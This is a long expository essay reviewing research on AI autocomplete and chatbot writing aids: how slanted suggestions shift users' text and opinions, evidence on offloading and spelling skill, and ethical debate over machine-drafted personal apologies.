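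Wording can change without the writer's opinions changing. Tom might send Maya a blander message than he would have typed himself and still feel the same about her. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggestions can affect both wording and opinions.

Researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 wrote without help. The others had inline suggestions from versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491 people). When a writer paused, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing it, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

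A separate group of 500 people judged which opinion each sentence expressed. In the group that wrote without help, 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that each model roughly doubled how likely people were to argue for its side. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each group that had a model's help moved about 0.29 points from the group without help, an effect size of d = 0.5.

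Some of the shift came from people accepting text to finish quickly. Those who spent less than 160 seconds on the task moved by 0.38 points. But people who took four to six minutes, ample time to write five sentences, still moved by 0.20. Participants also wrote an average of 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model.

Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about their own views. Of those who had written without help, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable model (d = 0.22). The critical model had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Opinions shifted less than half as much as the text did, so people evidently wrote some things they didn't fully come to believe.

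Few participants noticed the slant. When the model's suggestions opposed their view, 30 percent said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10 percent when the suggestions matched their view. Participants were also more likely to say the model had influenced their argument when its suggestions matched their view (34 percent) than when they opposed it (about 20 percent). People may find it easier to admit being influenced by suggestions they agree with.

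### More issues, and warnings that failed

The social media study was a single experiment on a fairly mild topic, so it left open whether people would change their opinions on issues they care about more. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the details.

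In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help, and others saw a model's suggestions, about 24 words long, in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments beforehand but saw no suggestions while writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the arguments alone don't account for the shift. But the suggestions and the list differed in more than one way. The suggestions kept appearing while people were deciding what to say, whereas people could skim the list and forget it.

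About 30 percent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the others because these people chose to accept none and may have differed from the rest to begin with. However, people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the model. If the same was true here, the group that accepted none would have included many opponents of testing, which should have made a shift in favour of testing harder to find.

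The other experiment dealt with this kind of problem by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the model continued with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. People who saw suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the position the suggestions supported, while people who wrote without help didn't move.

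The researchers also warned some participants before they started that the model was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither made a measurable difference. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

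One possible reason is that a general warning is hard to apply to a particular sentence. Someone may know that the model opposes the death penalty and still find its point about cruel punishment reasonable. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear beside the biased suggestions as people write, which these experiments didn't test.

### What happens while people write

These experiments compare groups before and after, or with and without suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens during the writing itself. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a model whose suggestions favoured one side. Straight afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session, showing every suggestion, and explained what they had been thinking at each point.

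One participant, P7, planned to write that social media helps people with particular interests, such as hobbies or philosophical debates, find each other. As P7 began typing, the model suggested whole sentences making a similar but more general point, that social media connects people from all over the world. P7 accepted two of them, explaining that they "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically" but didn't contradict the argument.

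P7 accepted the sentences, then found them generic and drew on their own experience to explain how social media connects people. P7's plan had started from that experience, which now supported a claim the model had supplied.

P7 also edited a suggestion that read "overall, social media is good for society". They deleted "overall" to make the claim more cautious, because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms, but they kept the statement that social media is good for society. P7 rejected at least one other suggestion to put the point in their own way. When asked whether the model had influenced the text, P7 said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

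P7 already saw social media fairly positively, so in this session the model changed how P7 made the point more than which side P7 took. Another participant, P15, had meant to write mainly about the benefits, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Each of these decisions was reasonable, but the model suggested only harms, so the text ended up one-sided.

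Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. In their account, a suggestion appears when the writer pauses to think, and the writer reads it before finishing the thought. Instead of asking "What do I think about this?", the writer asks "Do I agree with this suggestion?", which is easier to answer. Writers who agree, or at least don't disagree, tend to keep the text and add their own examples. Those who disagree may still write about the same topic to argue against the suggestion, as participants P5 and P12 did. Because writers can delete anything they don't like, they feel in control throughout.

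Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 sessions to see whether this pattern was common. The logs came from the 2023 social media experiment, so the analysis helps explain that result but doesn't repeat it with new people.

People with suggestions took about 31 percent of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. A suggestion was on their screen for roughly 110 seconds of a session of about 250. People without help also pause, and a simulation estimated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds of their sessions. The difference of about 40 seconds was probably spent reading and judging the suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saved far more time, perhaps because the suggestions they saw were shorter and appeared sooner.

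The researchers then sorted the text into 20 topics. In the group with the critical model, addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the suggestions and 14.5 percent of the finished text. Across all topics and both models, a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in its frequency in the text. For the parts people had typed themselves, the figure was 51 percent.

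The odds that a person wrote about a topic were also about four times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high counting only text they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the model's influence. A model continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the experiment assigned the models at random. People with the favourable model wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical model wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

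### How far the findings reach

The opinion experiments used models that favored one side far more strongly than an email program normally would. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the other view. To prevent this, they had to insert another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without it, a model might more often reinforce an opinion the writer has already expressed than contradict it.

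Agarwal and colleagues' model similarly suggested Western foods and festivals at first, but switched to Indian ones once the text provided an Indian context. An ordinary model may therefore influence writers most before they have typed much. P8, one of Bhat and colleagues' participants, was still thinking about the question when suggestions began to appear.

The participants were doing short, paid tasks. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes, and someone paid by the task has a reason to accept whatever the software suggests. People who worked slowly were less affected, so writers who care about the result may be harder to influence, but people often answer real messages in a hurry.

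It is also unclear how long the changes last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the task but not weeks after it, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. People who had just written in favour of something might also have answered the survey to match, without lastingly changing their minds. Naaman told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but the shift would have to last until polling day and affect how people vote, and the experiments tested neither. With daily use, the effect could build up, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions.

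Even so, the basic effect is well supported. Researchers randomly assigned people to models and found that opinions about social media shifted in both directions. They then found shifts again on five other issues with newer models. The size of the effect in everyday use is much less certain.

The findings about topics may matter more than those about opinions for a message to a friend. Tom is unlikely to change his political views while answering Maya, but an early suggestion could keep him from thinking of offering to bring dinner.

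### What writers can refuse, and what they gain

Writers refuse most suggestions. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepted 12 percent of the suggestions they saw, and kept typing within half a second after most of the others appeared. In the 2023 experiment, about a quarter of the people given suggestions accepted none. A trained writer in Bhat and colleagues' study tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing, but still saw some.

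In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions affected even people who accepted none of them. But this influence isn't always bad. P16 said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and both are relevant to whether social media is good for society. Buschek and colleagues likewise found that seeing several phrases helped people come up with ideas. If a friend had mentioned misinformation, few people would call P16's essay less authentic for discussing it.

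The comparison with a friend has limits, though. People usually know which way a friend leans, while most participants in these experiments thought the model was balanced. People also have different friends, whereas a single model can give the same idea to thousands of writers. Each writer gains something new, but their texts become more alike. In Bhat and colleagues' analysis, people writing without help covered a wider range of topics than those with either model. Part of that narrowing occurred because each model had instructions to argue one side, but Agarwal and colleagues found that texts became more similar even without such instructions.

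### Asking questions instead of supplying text

If people are influenced because they see finished sentences before forming their own ideas, a tool could help with ideas without supplying sentences. Arnold tried this in an exploratory study by offering writers either example sentences or the same content rephrased as questions. For a restaurant review, a writer might see either "The staff were friendly and quick" or "How was the service?" Writers often thought that even good example sentences were irrelevant, but found the questions relevant and useful.

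A suggested sentence about friendly staff doesn't help someone whose waiter was rude, but a question about the service suits either experience. The question could still influence which topics people cover, because it directs their attention to the service rather than, say, the noise. But the writer has to supply the judgement and the words. Arnold's study compared how writers saw the two kinds of help, and didn't test whether questions lead to less biased reviews or opinions.

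Showing fewer suggestions is a simpler change, but the caption experiment gives little reason to think it would help much. When the keyboard hid its lower-confidence suggestions, leaving only the most predictable ones, people still used almost one fewer unpredictable word than they did without suggestions, and their captions were the shortest of all.

Another option is to make the writer do more before accepting text. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a prototype for revising a draft. The writer types the revision while the model offers the next few words on buttons, whereas a chatbot would normally produce the whole revision at once. In the paper's example, a writer called Alex is describing a book. Offered "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", she picks "presents" because it doesn't exaggerate. She might not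 have noticed "revolutionized" in a finished paragraph. But she has to make many small decisions, and each takes time, as on a phone keyboard.

Bhat and colleagues recommend using inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting ideas that might change it in a sidebar. They also suggest showing several options, so that no single sentence looks like the default. They haven't tested these designs. Naaman's own solution is to write down his thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

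## Evidence on spelling, memory and writing skill

To learn whether people who have used word completion for years can still spell a word like "restaurant" by hand, researchers have to test them without it. Measuring the time it saves doesn't answer that question. Researchers have rarely run such tests for word completion, so most of the evidence comes from related tools.

### Cognitive offloading

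Cognitive offloading means using something outside the mind to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. This frees attention for other things, but people may get less practice at the work they offload.

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) measured this trade-off in three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed the original and their copy one at a time. In the first experiment, half of them had to wait two seconds whenever they wanted to see the original again. That half looked back less often and relied more on memory. This made them worse at copying, but in a surprise test afterwards they remembered the arrangements better than people who could look back immediately.

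In the second experiment, offloading harmed memory even when people knew about the test. In the third, the researchers forced some people to look back as often as possible, and those who knew a test was coming almost completely made up for the harm. Someone who wants to learn a spelling may therefore be able to learn it from a suggestion, but people texting a friend rarely have that goal.

Word completion could help or harm spelling. When Tom types "rest" and taps "restaurant", he misses a chance to recall where the U goes. But he also sees the correct spelling, and without the suggestion he might have practised a wrong one.

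In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. They expect people to lose skills they stop practising, but think basic abilities may decline less, partly because even deliberate training hardly changes them. If they are right, someone who relies on word completion might forget how to spell "restaurant" but probably won't find it harder to concentrate.

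Two studies of AI and skill tested tools that do much more of the task than a keyboard does. In one experiment, high school students who could get answers from an AI tool did better on math practice problems than students without it, but worse on a later test. Students whose AI tutor probed their knowledge instead of giving answers did no worse than those without AI. In the other study, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before they had an AI detection tool. After the tool arrived, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. All the doctors had access to the tool, so the study had no comparison group to rule out other changes during those months.

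People who use word completion still type most words themselves, as Li and Feit's participants did, so they keep most of their spelling practice. But if they use suggestions mainly for long words, they may lose practice at the words that are hardest to spell.

### Typing Chinese by sound

Most people in mainland China choose words from a list whenever they type. They use pinyin, a system for writing the sounds of Mandarin in Latin letters. *Differential impacts of different keyboard inputting methods on reading and writing skills* (Siok and Liu, 2018) gives the example of *dongwuyuan* ("zoo"). The user types the whole word, or just "dwy", and picks the right characters from a list that puts common words first. The user has to recognise the characters but doesn't have to remember how to write them.

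This could matter more in Chinese than in English, because characters don't spell out their sounds and children learn them by copying them repeatedly. A person with character amnesia can read a character but can't remember how to write it by hand.

*A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting* includes an analysis of which characters people forget. They forget a character more often if it is rare, has many strokes or was learned late. Ordinary forgetting would produce much the same pattern. The analysis compares characters rather than comparing pinyin typists with other people, so it can't show whether keyboards cause the forgetting.

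The concern about children comes mainly from *China's language input system in the digital age affects children's reading development* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2013), a study of more than 5,000 schoolchildren in which those who used pinyin typing more tended to read less well. Hirshon (2013) reports for the American Association for the Advancement of Science that 28 percent had severe reading difficulties, a large increase over ten years. The number of children counted as having such difficulties depends on the scoring method, as a chart from the University of Hong Kong's State Key Lab (2012) shows for children two grades behind in reading.

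A correlation like this has several possible explanations. Children who type a lot may spend less time reading books or writing by hand, and children who struggle with characters may prefer to type by sound. Chinese childhoods also changed in many other ways over those ten years. *China's popular language input system and neurodevelopment of reading* discusses a later brain-imaging study that compared children aged 9 to 11 who typed in pinyin more often with those who did so less often. The frequent typists had weaker activity in some areas involved in reading, but the scans can't show whether typing caused the difference, and the same confounds apply.

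Siok, who had worked on the 2013 study, and Liu then compared 97 university students in Hong Kong who typed by sound with 94 who typed by shape, mostly using keys that stand for parts of a character. The students wrote 96 characters from dictation and read 300 aloud. Siok and Liu adjusted the scores for age, school exam results in Chinese, typing speed and time spent typing.

| Test | Typed by sound | Typed by shape |
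|---|---|---|
| Dictation, out of 96, unadjusted | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Dictation, adjusted | 61.5 | 67.0 |
| Reading aloud, out of 300, unadjusted | 266.6 | 269.2 |
| Reading aloud, adjusted | 265.7 | 270.1 |

Both groups failed to write about a third of the dictated characters, many of which were rare in print. The difference between the groups was small by comparison, and only the adjusted differences were statistically significant. Adjusting for typing speed may also have exaggerated the difference in dictation. Students who typed by sound were faster overall, so the adjustment partly compares slower sound typists with faster shape typists. Among students who typed by shape, the faster typists did better in dictation.

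The students who typed by sound the most didn't have the lowest scores, as they should have if this typing weakened their knowledge of characters. Time spent writing by hand didn't significantly predict scores in either group. Siok and Liu suggest that these high-achieving students may have been less vulnerable to a lack of handwriting practice, so children could still be affected.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of picking from a list, because most people in both groups did that. Of the 94 students who typed by shape, 72 used a method called Quick, in which the user enters the first and last parts of a character and then chooses from a list. The groups differed in whether they had to think about the character's sound or its shape. English completion is closer to Quick, because Tom has to recall the first letters of "restaurant" before the keyboard can offer it.

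### Essays written with a chatbot

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), is the most widely discussed study of offloading in writing. The researchers asked 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, to write essays on college entrance exam topics, with 20 minutes for each. Eighteen people could use only ChatGPT, 18 could use websites but no chatbots, and 18 had no tools. Each person attended three sessions under the same condition, and the study lasted four months.

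The researchers recorded brain activity through scalp electrodes and estimated connectivity, a measure of how activity at one electrode relates to activity at another. Connectivity was generally strongest in people writing without tools and weakest in those using ChatGPT. After each session, the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group couldn't quote one correctly.

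| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The first result is striking, but most ChatGPT users could quote their essays once they knew they would be asked to. As in Grinschgl and colleagues' third experiment, expecting a test seems to have offset much of the loss of memory.

The evidence on whether using ChatGPT had weakened people's ability to write without it comes from a fourth session, which only 18 people attended. The nine who had used ChatGPT in earlier sessions wrote without tools, and the nine who had written unaided used ChatGPT. According to the detailed interview results, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users quoted their new essays correctly, compared with one of the nine people using ChatGPT for the first time in the study. That would mean poor recall came from using ChatGPT for the current essay,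 not from a lasting loss. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in a comment on the study that its discussion section describes the result the other way round.

The brain recordings from this session are also ambiguous. Former ChatGPT users showed lower connectivity than the unaided group had reached by its second or third session, but higher than that group had shown in its first. The comparison with the first session seems fairer, since this was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided session, and it shows no deficit. They were also writing about a topic they had covered before, which could have affected the recordings.

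Stanković and colleagues estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They add that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. Lower connectivity could reflect less motivation or a change in attention. Quoting one sentence is also a poor test of whether someone has understood an argument. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's underlying idea of thinking is flawed as well as its technique. There seems to be no published replication.

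Even if the findings hold up, they concern a tool that could write the whole essay. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the ChatGPT group's essays as mostly copied and pasted by the third session, and people unsurprisingly struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. With word completion, the writer still has to compose each sentence.

*Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (Chen, 2026) tested unaided writing more directly. The study followed 168 Chinese students in six English writing classes for eight weeks. Two classes used no AI, two could use ChatGPT freely, and two could ask it for feedback, questions and help with language but not for complete paragraphs or arguments. Everyone then wrote an essay without AI. On five-point scales, students whose ChatGPT use had been limited scored 0.27 points higher for writing quality and 0.42 points higher for depth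 of argument than those who had used it freely.

With only six classes, these differences were borderline statistically significant. Students in the classes with limits also had to explain how they used each suggestion, which may have helped them more than the limits did. Still, Chen's distinction between handing over wording and handing over reasoning is useful. A writer hands over very little reasoning by accepting a completed word, but can hand over more by accepting a suggested sentence, especially if it interrupts an idea, as in Bhat and colleagues' study.

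### Texting and predictive text

Concern about phones and spelling began with abbreviations such as "CU L8R", but researchers have found little sign that these harm children's literacy. *A longitudinal study of children's text messaging and literacy development* (2011) followed 119 children aged 8 to 12 over a school year, because earlier studies had found that children who used more abbreviations tended to read and spell better. Abbreviating is almost the opposite of accepting a suggested word, though, because a child who writes "L8R" has to work out how the word sounds and find another way to spell it.

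In *Use of predictive text in text messaging*, Waldron, Wood and Kemp (2016) studied predictive text among primary pupils, secondary pupils and university students. The Nuffield Foundation's *Text Messaging and Grammatical Development* appears to describe the same project and lists 83 primary pupils, 78 secondary pupils and 49 undergraduates. The researchers collected text messages and gave participants standard tests of spelling and grammar at the start and a year later.

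Secondary pupils who used predictive text made more genuine spelling errors in their messages than those who didn't. University students made fewer grammatical errors when they used it. Neither result shows how predictive text affects skill, because poor spellers may be more likely to turn it on, and the tool may remove errors from a message or add wrong words to it.

The tests a year later are more relevant. Among primary and secondary pupils, how consistently they used predictive text was unrelated to their spelling, their understanding of grammar or their grasp of letter patterns in words. The university students who used it more consistently had weaker morphological awareness, the knowledge of how words are built from parts such as "un-" and "-ness". This could be an early sign of harm, a chance result in a small group, or a sign that students who are less sure how words are built rely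 more on suggestions.

The lack of a link in schoolchildren is mildly reassuring. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to use predictive text, and many participants' use changed during the year, which makes a gradual effect harder to detect. The study also predates keyboards and email programs that suggest whole phrases. It doesn't isolate the effect of autocorrection, which could affect learning differently because it can fix a misspelling without the writer noticing.

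Evidence on attention is even less direct. In *The Influence of Texting Language on Grammar and Executive Functions*, primary school children who used more abbreviations did slightly better on a test of selective attention, though the result was borderline. *Use of mobile and cordless phones and change in cognitive function* followed 412 Australian primary school children and found significant associations in 4 of 26 comparisons, not all in the same direction. Chance alone would produce one or two. The study measured voice calls, so it provides no evidence about typing suggestions.

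Most of the long-term evidence on how word completion affects unaided skill comes from one year-long observational study. The month-long keyboard trials with people with tetraplegia and Weinberg's three months with his own language model measured only how people wrote with the tools. A better test would turn off suggestions for a randomly chosen group for several months, then give everyone a handwritten spelling test. It would need to include people with dyslexia as a separate group, since they may depend on suggestions for spellings they never knew.

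## Arguments about machine-drafted personal messages

Most of the evidence so far concerns the person typing, but a personal message also has a recipient, who has to decide what it shows about the sender. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define the term as communication between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. Talking to Siri doesn't count, because Siri doesn't represent another person.

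The definition covers both an autocorrected typo and a love letter written entirely by a chatbot. Hancock and colleagues therefore distinguish such tools by how much of the message they change, how far they act without supervision, and what goal they serve, such as making the sender seem trustworthy or funny. They propose research on the design of the tools and on their effects on language, relationships and policy. They ask, for example, whether expressions of affection or gratitude lose value when AI helps to produce them, since partners care about each other's effort.

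Suppose Tom promised to drive Maya to a hospital appointment and forgot. He is sorry, but everything he writes sounds defensive. He pastes her angry message into a chatbot, asks it to write an apology and sends the result as his own.

### Effort as evidence of care

When Tom apologizes for hurting Maya, she can't see whether he is sorry, and anyone who wants her forgiveness will say they are. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that a careful apology is better evidence than the word "sorry" because thinking takes effort. If Tom didn't value the friendship, he wouldn't spend an evening working out how he had hurt her.

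Suppose a warm response from Maya is worth 10 units of effort to the sender. Writing a thoughtful apology takes 6 units for a caring sender, because he has been thinking about her anyway, and 14 for an indifferent one. A machine-drafted apology takes either of them 1 unit.

| Sender | Gain from writing the apology | Gain from sending a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Indifferent | 10 − 14 = −4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

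When people have to write their own apologies, only those who care write a thoughtful one, so receiving it shows that the sender cares. Once a machine can draft the apology, people who don't care send thoughtful ones too, and the recipient can no longer tell from the apology whether the sender cares.

The gains of 9 last only until Maya learns to expect drafts. Suppose half the people who apologise to her care, and she comes to respond half as warmly. Either kind of sender then gets 5 − 1 = 4 from using a draft. The caring sender does as well as he did before drafts and the indifferent one does better, but Maya can no longer tell them apart. A caring sender who still writes his own apology now gets 5 − 6 = −1, because she can't tell that he wrote it.

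If eight in ten senders care, her response is worth 8, and a caring sender who uses a draft gets 7, more than he got by writing the message himself. The damage should therefore be greatest where people have little reason to trust each other. Wojtowicz and DeDeo similarly expect most harm early in relationships and between strangers, because reputation and repeated dealings can replace proof that takes effort. But even old friends may need that proof after one has let the other down.

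If a tool only halves the effort of writing an apology, to 3 for the caring sender and 7 for the uncaring one, the apology can still show that the sender cares when there is less to gain by faking it. Both would write for a response worth 10, but only the caring sender would write for one worth 5.

An apology can also show understanding. If Tom mentions that Maya had to find a taxi while frightened and that she arrived late, he shows that he knows what he did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that an apology needs both effort and understanding. A chatbot that has read Maya's message can also supply these details, so including them no longer shows that Tom worked them out himself.

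The best reply is that people can show care in other ways. Tom can choose between drafts, cut a sentence that blames the traffic, apologise that evening instead of two days later, and drive Maya to her next appointment. Maya can't see him choosing and editing, so these are weak evidence of care. The drive is better evidence because it takes as much of his time as before.

Even before chatbots, effort was also an unreliable guide to how much a sender cares. Battisti (2025) points out in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* that some people apologise well with little effort, and nobody thinks this wrong. Someone who asks for help because he doubts his own words may be more committed than someone who avoids the conversation. If writing took an effort of 14, a caring but inarticulate sender in the example might send nothing and seem indifferent, but a machine draft would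 let him answer.

### Honesty and borrowed words

Even if Tom cares, he may have misled Maya. She will probably assume that he came up with the words himself. He knows this, benefits from it and doesn't correct her. She is also unlikely to find out, a point that *A perishable ability?* (2025) makes about love letters written by ChatGPT.

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, use the term "covert triad" for a relationship that seems to involve two people but has a third participant that only one of them knows about. In one of the public accounts they analysed, a woman found that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. The top commenter objected mainly to his lying about it.

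People who defend machine-drafted personal messages reply that people have long borrowed words. One person compared it to choosing a greeting card. People have also copied poems or asked an articulate friend for help. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) compares AI writing tools to Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man.

These precedents differ in what the recipient believes. Everyone knows that a card company wrote the verse, so Maya gives Tom credit only for remembering the date and choosing the card. He doesn't mislead her if he quotes a poem and names the poet, but he does if he copies an obscure poem and lets her think he wrote it. The woman who received Cyrano's letters was misled in the same way. When convention leads the recipient to expect borrowed words, the sender is being open even without mentioning them.

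Hancock and colleagues say it would be absurd to require a notice that a message has been autocorrected. They suggest that people might accept AI help in business messages, where they expect some strategy, but find it deceptive between romantic partners. The researchers also expect these norms to change.

If everyone came to assume that apologies were machine-drafted, Tom's apology would no longer deceive Maya, but it would also no longer show her that he had made an effort, even if he had written it himself. That assumption would therefore answer the honesty argument but strengthen the signalling one.

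Tom could instead tell Maya about the chatbot. But *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) found that people want others to disclose AI use and also penalise them for it, which gives people a reason to stay silent. The study used a work email and a social media post, so the penalty might differ between friends. Hancock and colleagues add that broad disclosure rules could burden people who need such tools to communicate.

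### Apologising in person

Maya might still be unhappy if Tom told her everything. Battisti explains this by distinguishing two kinds of duty between partners. A man who has promised to mow the lawn can pay a gardener to do it, because only the result matters. But if his partner's sister dies, he can't pay a psychologist to console his partner in his place, however good the psychologist is.

Battisti puts apologising in the second group. An apology has to come from the sender's own thinking and feeling, and has to fit the person the partner knows. A chatbot trained on Tom's old messages might imitate him well enough to meet the second requirement, but Tom still wouldn't have done the thinking. *Losing Our Voice?* (Robbins and Blundell, 2026) gives a simpler example. If your partner sent his mother to apologise because she was better at it, you wouldn't count that as his apology.

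The comparison is imperfect because Tom reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it himself. Lavazza (2025) argues in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us* that people who use AI reflectively, as a co-author, may engage more deeply with what they owe each other. They might keep revising a draft until it expresses something they had felt but couldn't say.

In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025), a reply to Lavazza, Battisti agrees that writing an apology with ChatGPT can help a relationship, but objects that the recipient can't tell who contributed what. He accepts using ChatGPT as a proofreader. If it helped write the apology, he thinks the recipient could wait and see whether the sender learns to apologise better.

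Lavazza also draws on Kant's view that an act has moral worth when a person does it out of duty. On that view, someone who has ChatGPT write an apology because he knows he ought to apologise could deserve credit. Battisti answers that duty requires only what a person can do, so Tom owes Maya the best apology he can write himself, even a clumsy one.

Much of this dispute is about whether finding the words is part of apologising. Wang and Luppi distinguish having a feeling from "articulation labor", the work of putting it into words another person can receive. Tom could lie awake thinking about what he did and still not find a sentence that works. Asking a chatbot for that sentence seems much less serious than asking it what he should be sorry for, but the two tasks overlap. One person in Wang and Luppi's study couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they started typing to ChatGPT.

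Friends also help people word apologies. Battisti accepts the comparison with AI and concludes that a friend who dictates the message raises the same problem. He sees no such problem when a friend or chatbot asks questions that help the sender understand their own feelings. He thinks AI is the greater concern because it is always available and unlikely to refuse.

### Lost practice

Robbins and Blundell fear that people could lose the ability to write a loving message, much as some have lost the skill of memorising phone numbers. Losing the ability to write a loving message would matter more, because people rarely need to memorise phone numbers, while Tom also needs to express his feelings when he is sitting beside Maya's hospital bed and can't consult a chatbot.

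Robbins and Blundell also worry about people who already write well enough. One of them has a partner who writes her cheesy poems. He refuses to use AI, but someone like him might start if his own poems seemed poor beside everyone else's. They concede that imperfect writing could become more valuable, as homemade biscuits did once factories made perfect ones. However, people can ask a language model to add imperfections.

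Drafts might also teach people. Tom could notice that a good apology names the harm and leaves out the excuse, then write the next one himself. And if he would otherwise have sent nothing, he loses no practice by using a draft. The studies of skill described earlier don't settle whether the teaching or the lost practice has the stronger effect, because they tested spelling and essays, not apologies. The closest is Chen's classroom study, which gives weak evidence for asking a chatbot for comments instead of a draft.

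### Control over the suggestions

A company that supplies suggestions also decides what they should be like. In the Stanford HAI article, Jeff Hancock asks whether an agent that is supposed to work for him but belongs to Google might have interests that conflict with his.

A writing tool can push people toward one style even when its makers mean well. Hancock and colleagues describe Just Not Sorry, a browser extension aimed at women that flagged words such as "sorry" and "I think" in emails. It was meant to make the writers sound more confident, but it also promoted a brasher style as the right one. Wang and Luppi found that people described AI drafts as smoother and more like the language of therapy than their own writing. They connect this to a largely Anglophone, middle-class way of talking about feelings, which very many people now get from a few models.

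The usual reply is that senders remain in control. Hancock and colleagues note that someone offered suggested replies can choose one, change it or ignore them all. This is a good answer to the claim that the company decides what Tom sends, but a weaker one to the claim that the company influences him. In the opinion experiments described earlier, suggestions seemed to affect even writers who accepted none.

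Outside influence is not new either, since advice columns and self-help books have promoted the same emotional style for decades. But Tom can put down a book before he writes, whereas inline suggestions appear while he is still deciding what to say.

### The other person's privacy

When Tom pastes Maya's message into a chatbot, he shares her words as well as his own. She may have mentioned a diagnosis that she has told only him. She didn't choose the company that receives her message and may never know he sent it there. A person in an earlier study, quoted by Wang and Luppi, hesitated to paste in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts". Others share far more, such as the journalist who uploaded the full chat history of her relationship and asked the model to assess how she and her boyfriend communicated.

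People have long shown such messages to friends, and Battisti considers the objection that a chatbot might be more private. Maya may well mind a mutual friend knowing about her diagnosis more than a company's computer processing it. But a friend can judge what to keep private, while what happens to the text on the computer depends on the company's rules, which Maya hasn't agreed to.

Tom can avoid much of the problem by describing the situation without her name or exact words. He could also use a model that runs on his own phone, as keyboard models often do. Neither step addresses the other arguments, but this argument may be the easiest to deal with in practice.

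### Need and kindness

Without help, some people write messages that fail, or never write them at all. This is clearest for people with dyslexia and people who use speech devices. An earlier section describes their experiences with these tools. Battisti gives the example of a couple who don't share a first language and struggle to make up after an argument. He thinks an AI tool could strengthen their relationship.

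Some people need help writing personal messages for reasons other than disability or language. One person in Wang and Luppi's study said, "I knew I was sorry", but couldn't find a way to apologize without sounding defensive. Citing the philosopher E. Anderson, they note that many men grow up without learning to put feelings into words. Women often ask friends to help interpret men's brief messages and write replies. A tool that helped men explain themselves might reduce that work, though it might also give women AI-written messages to interpret.

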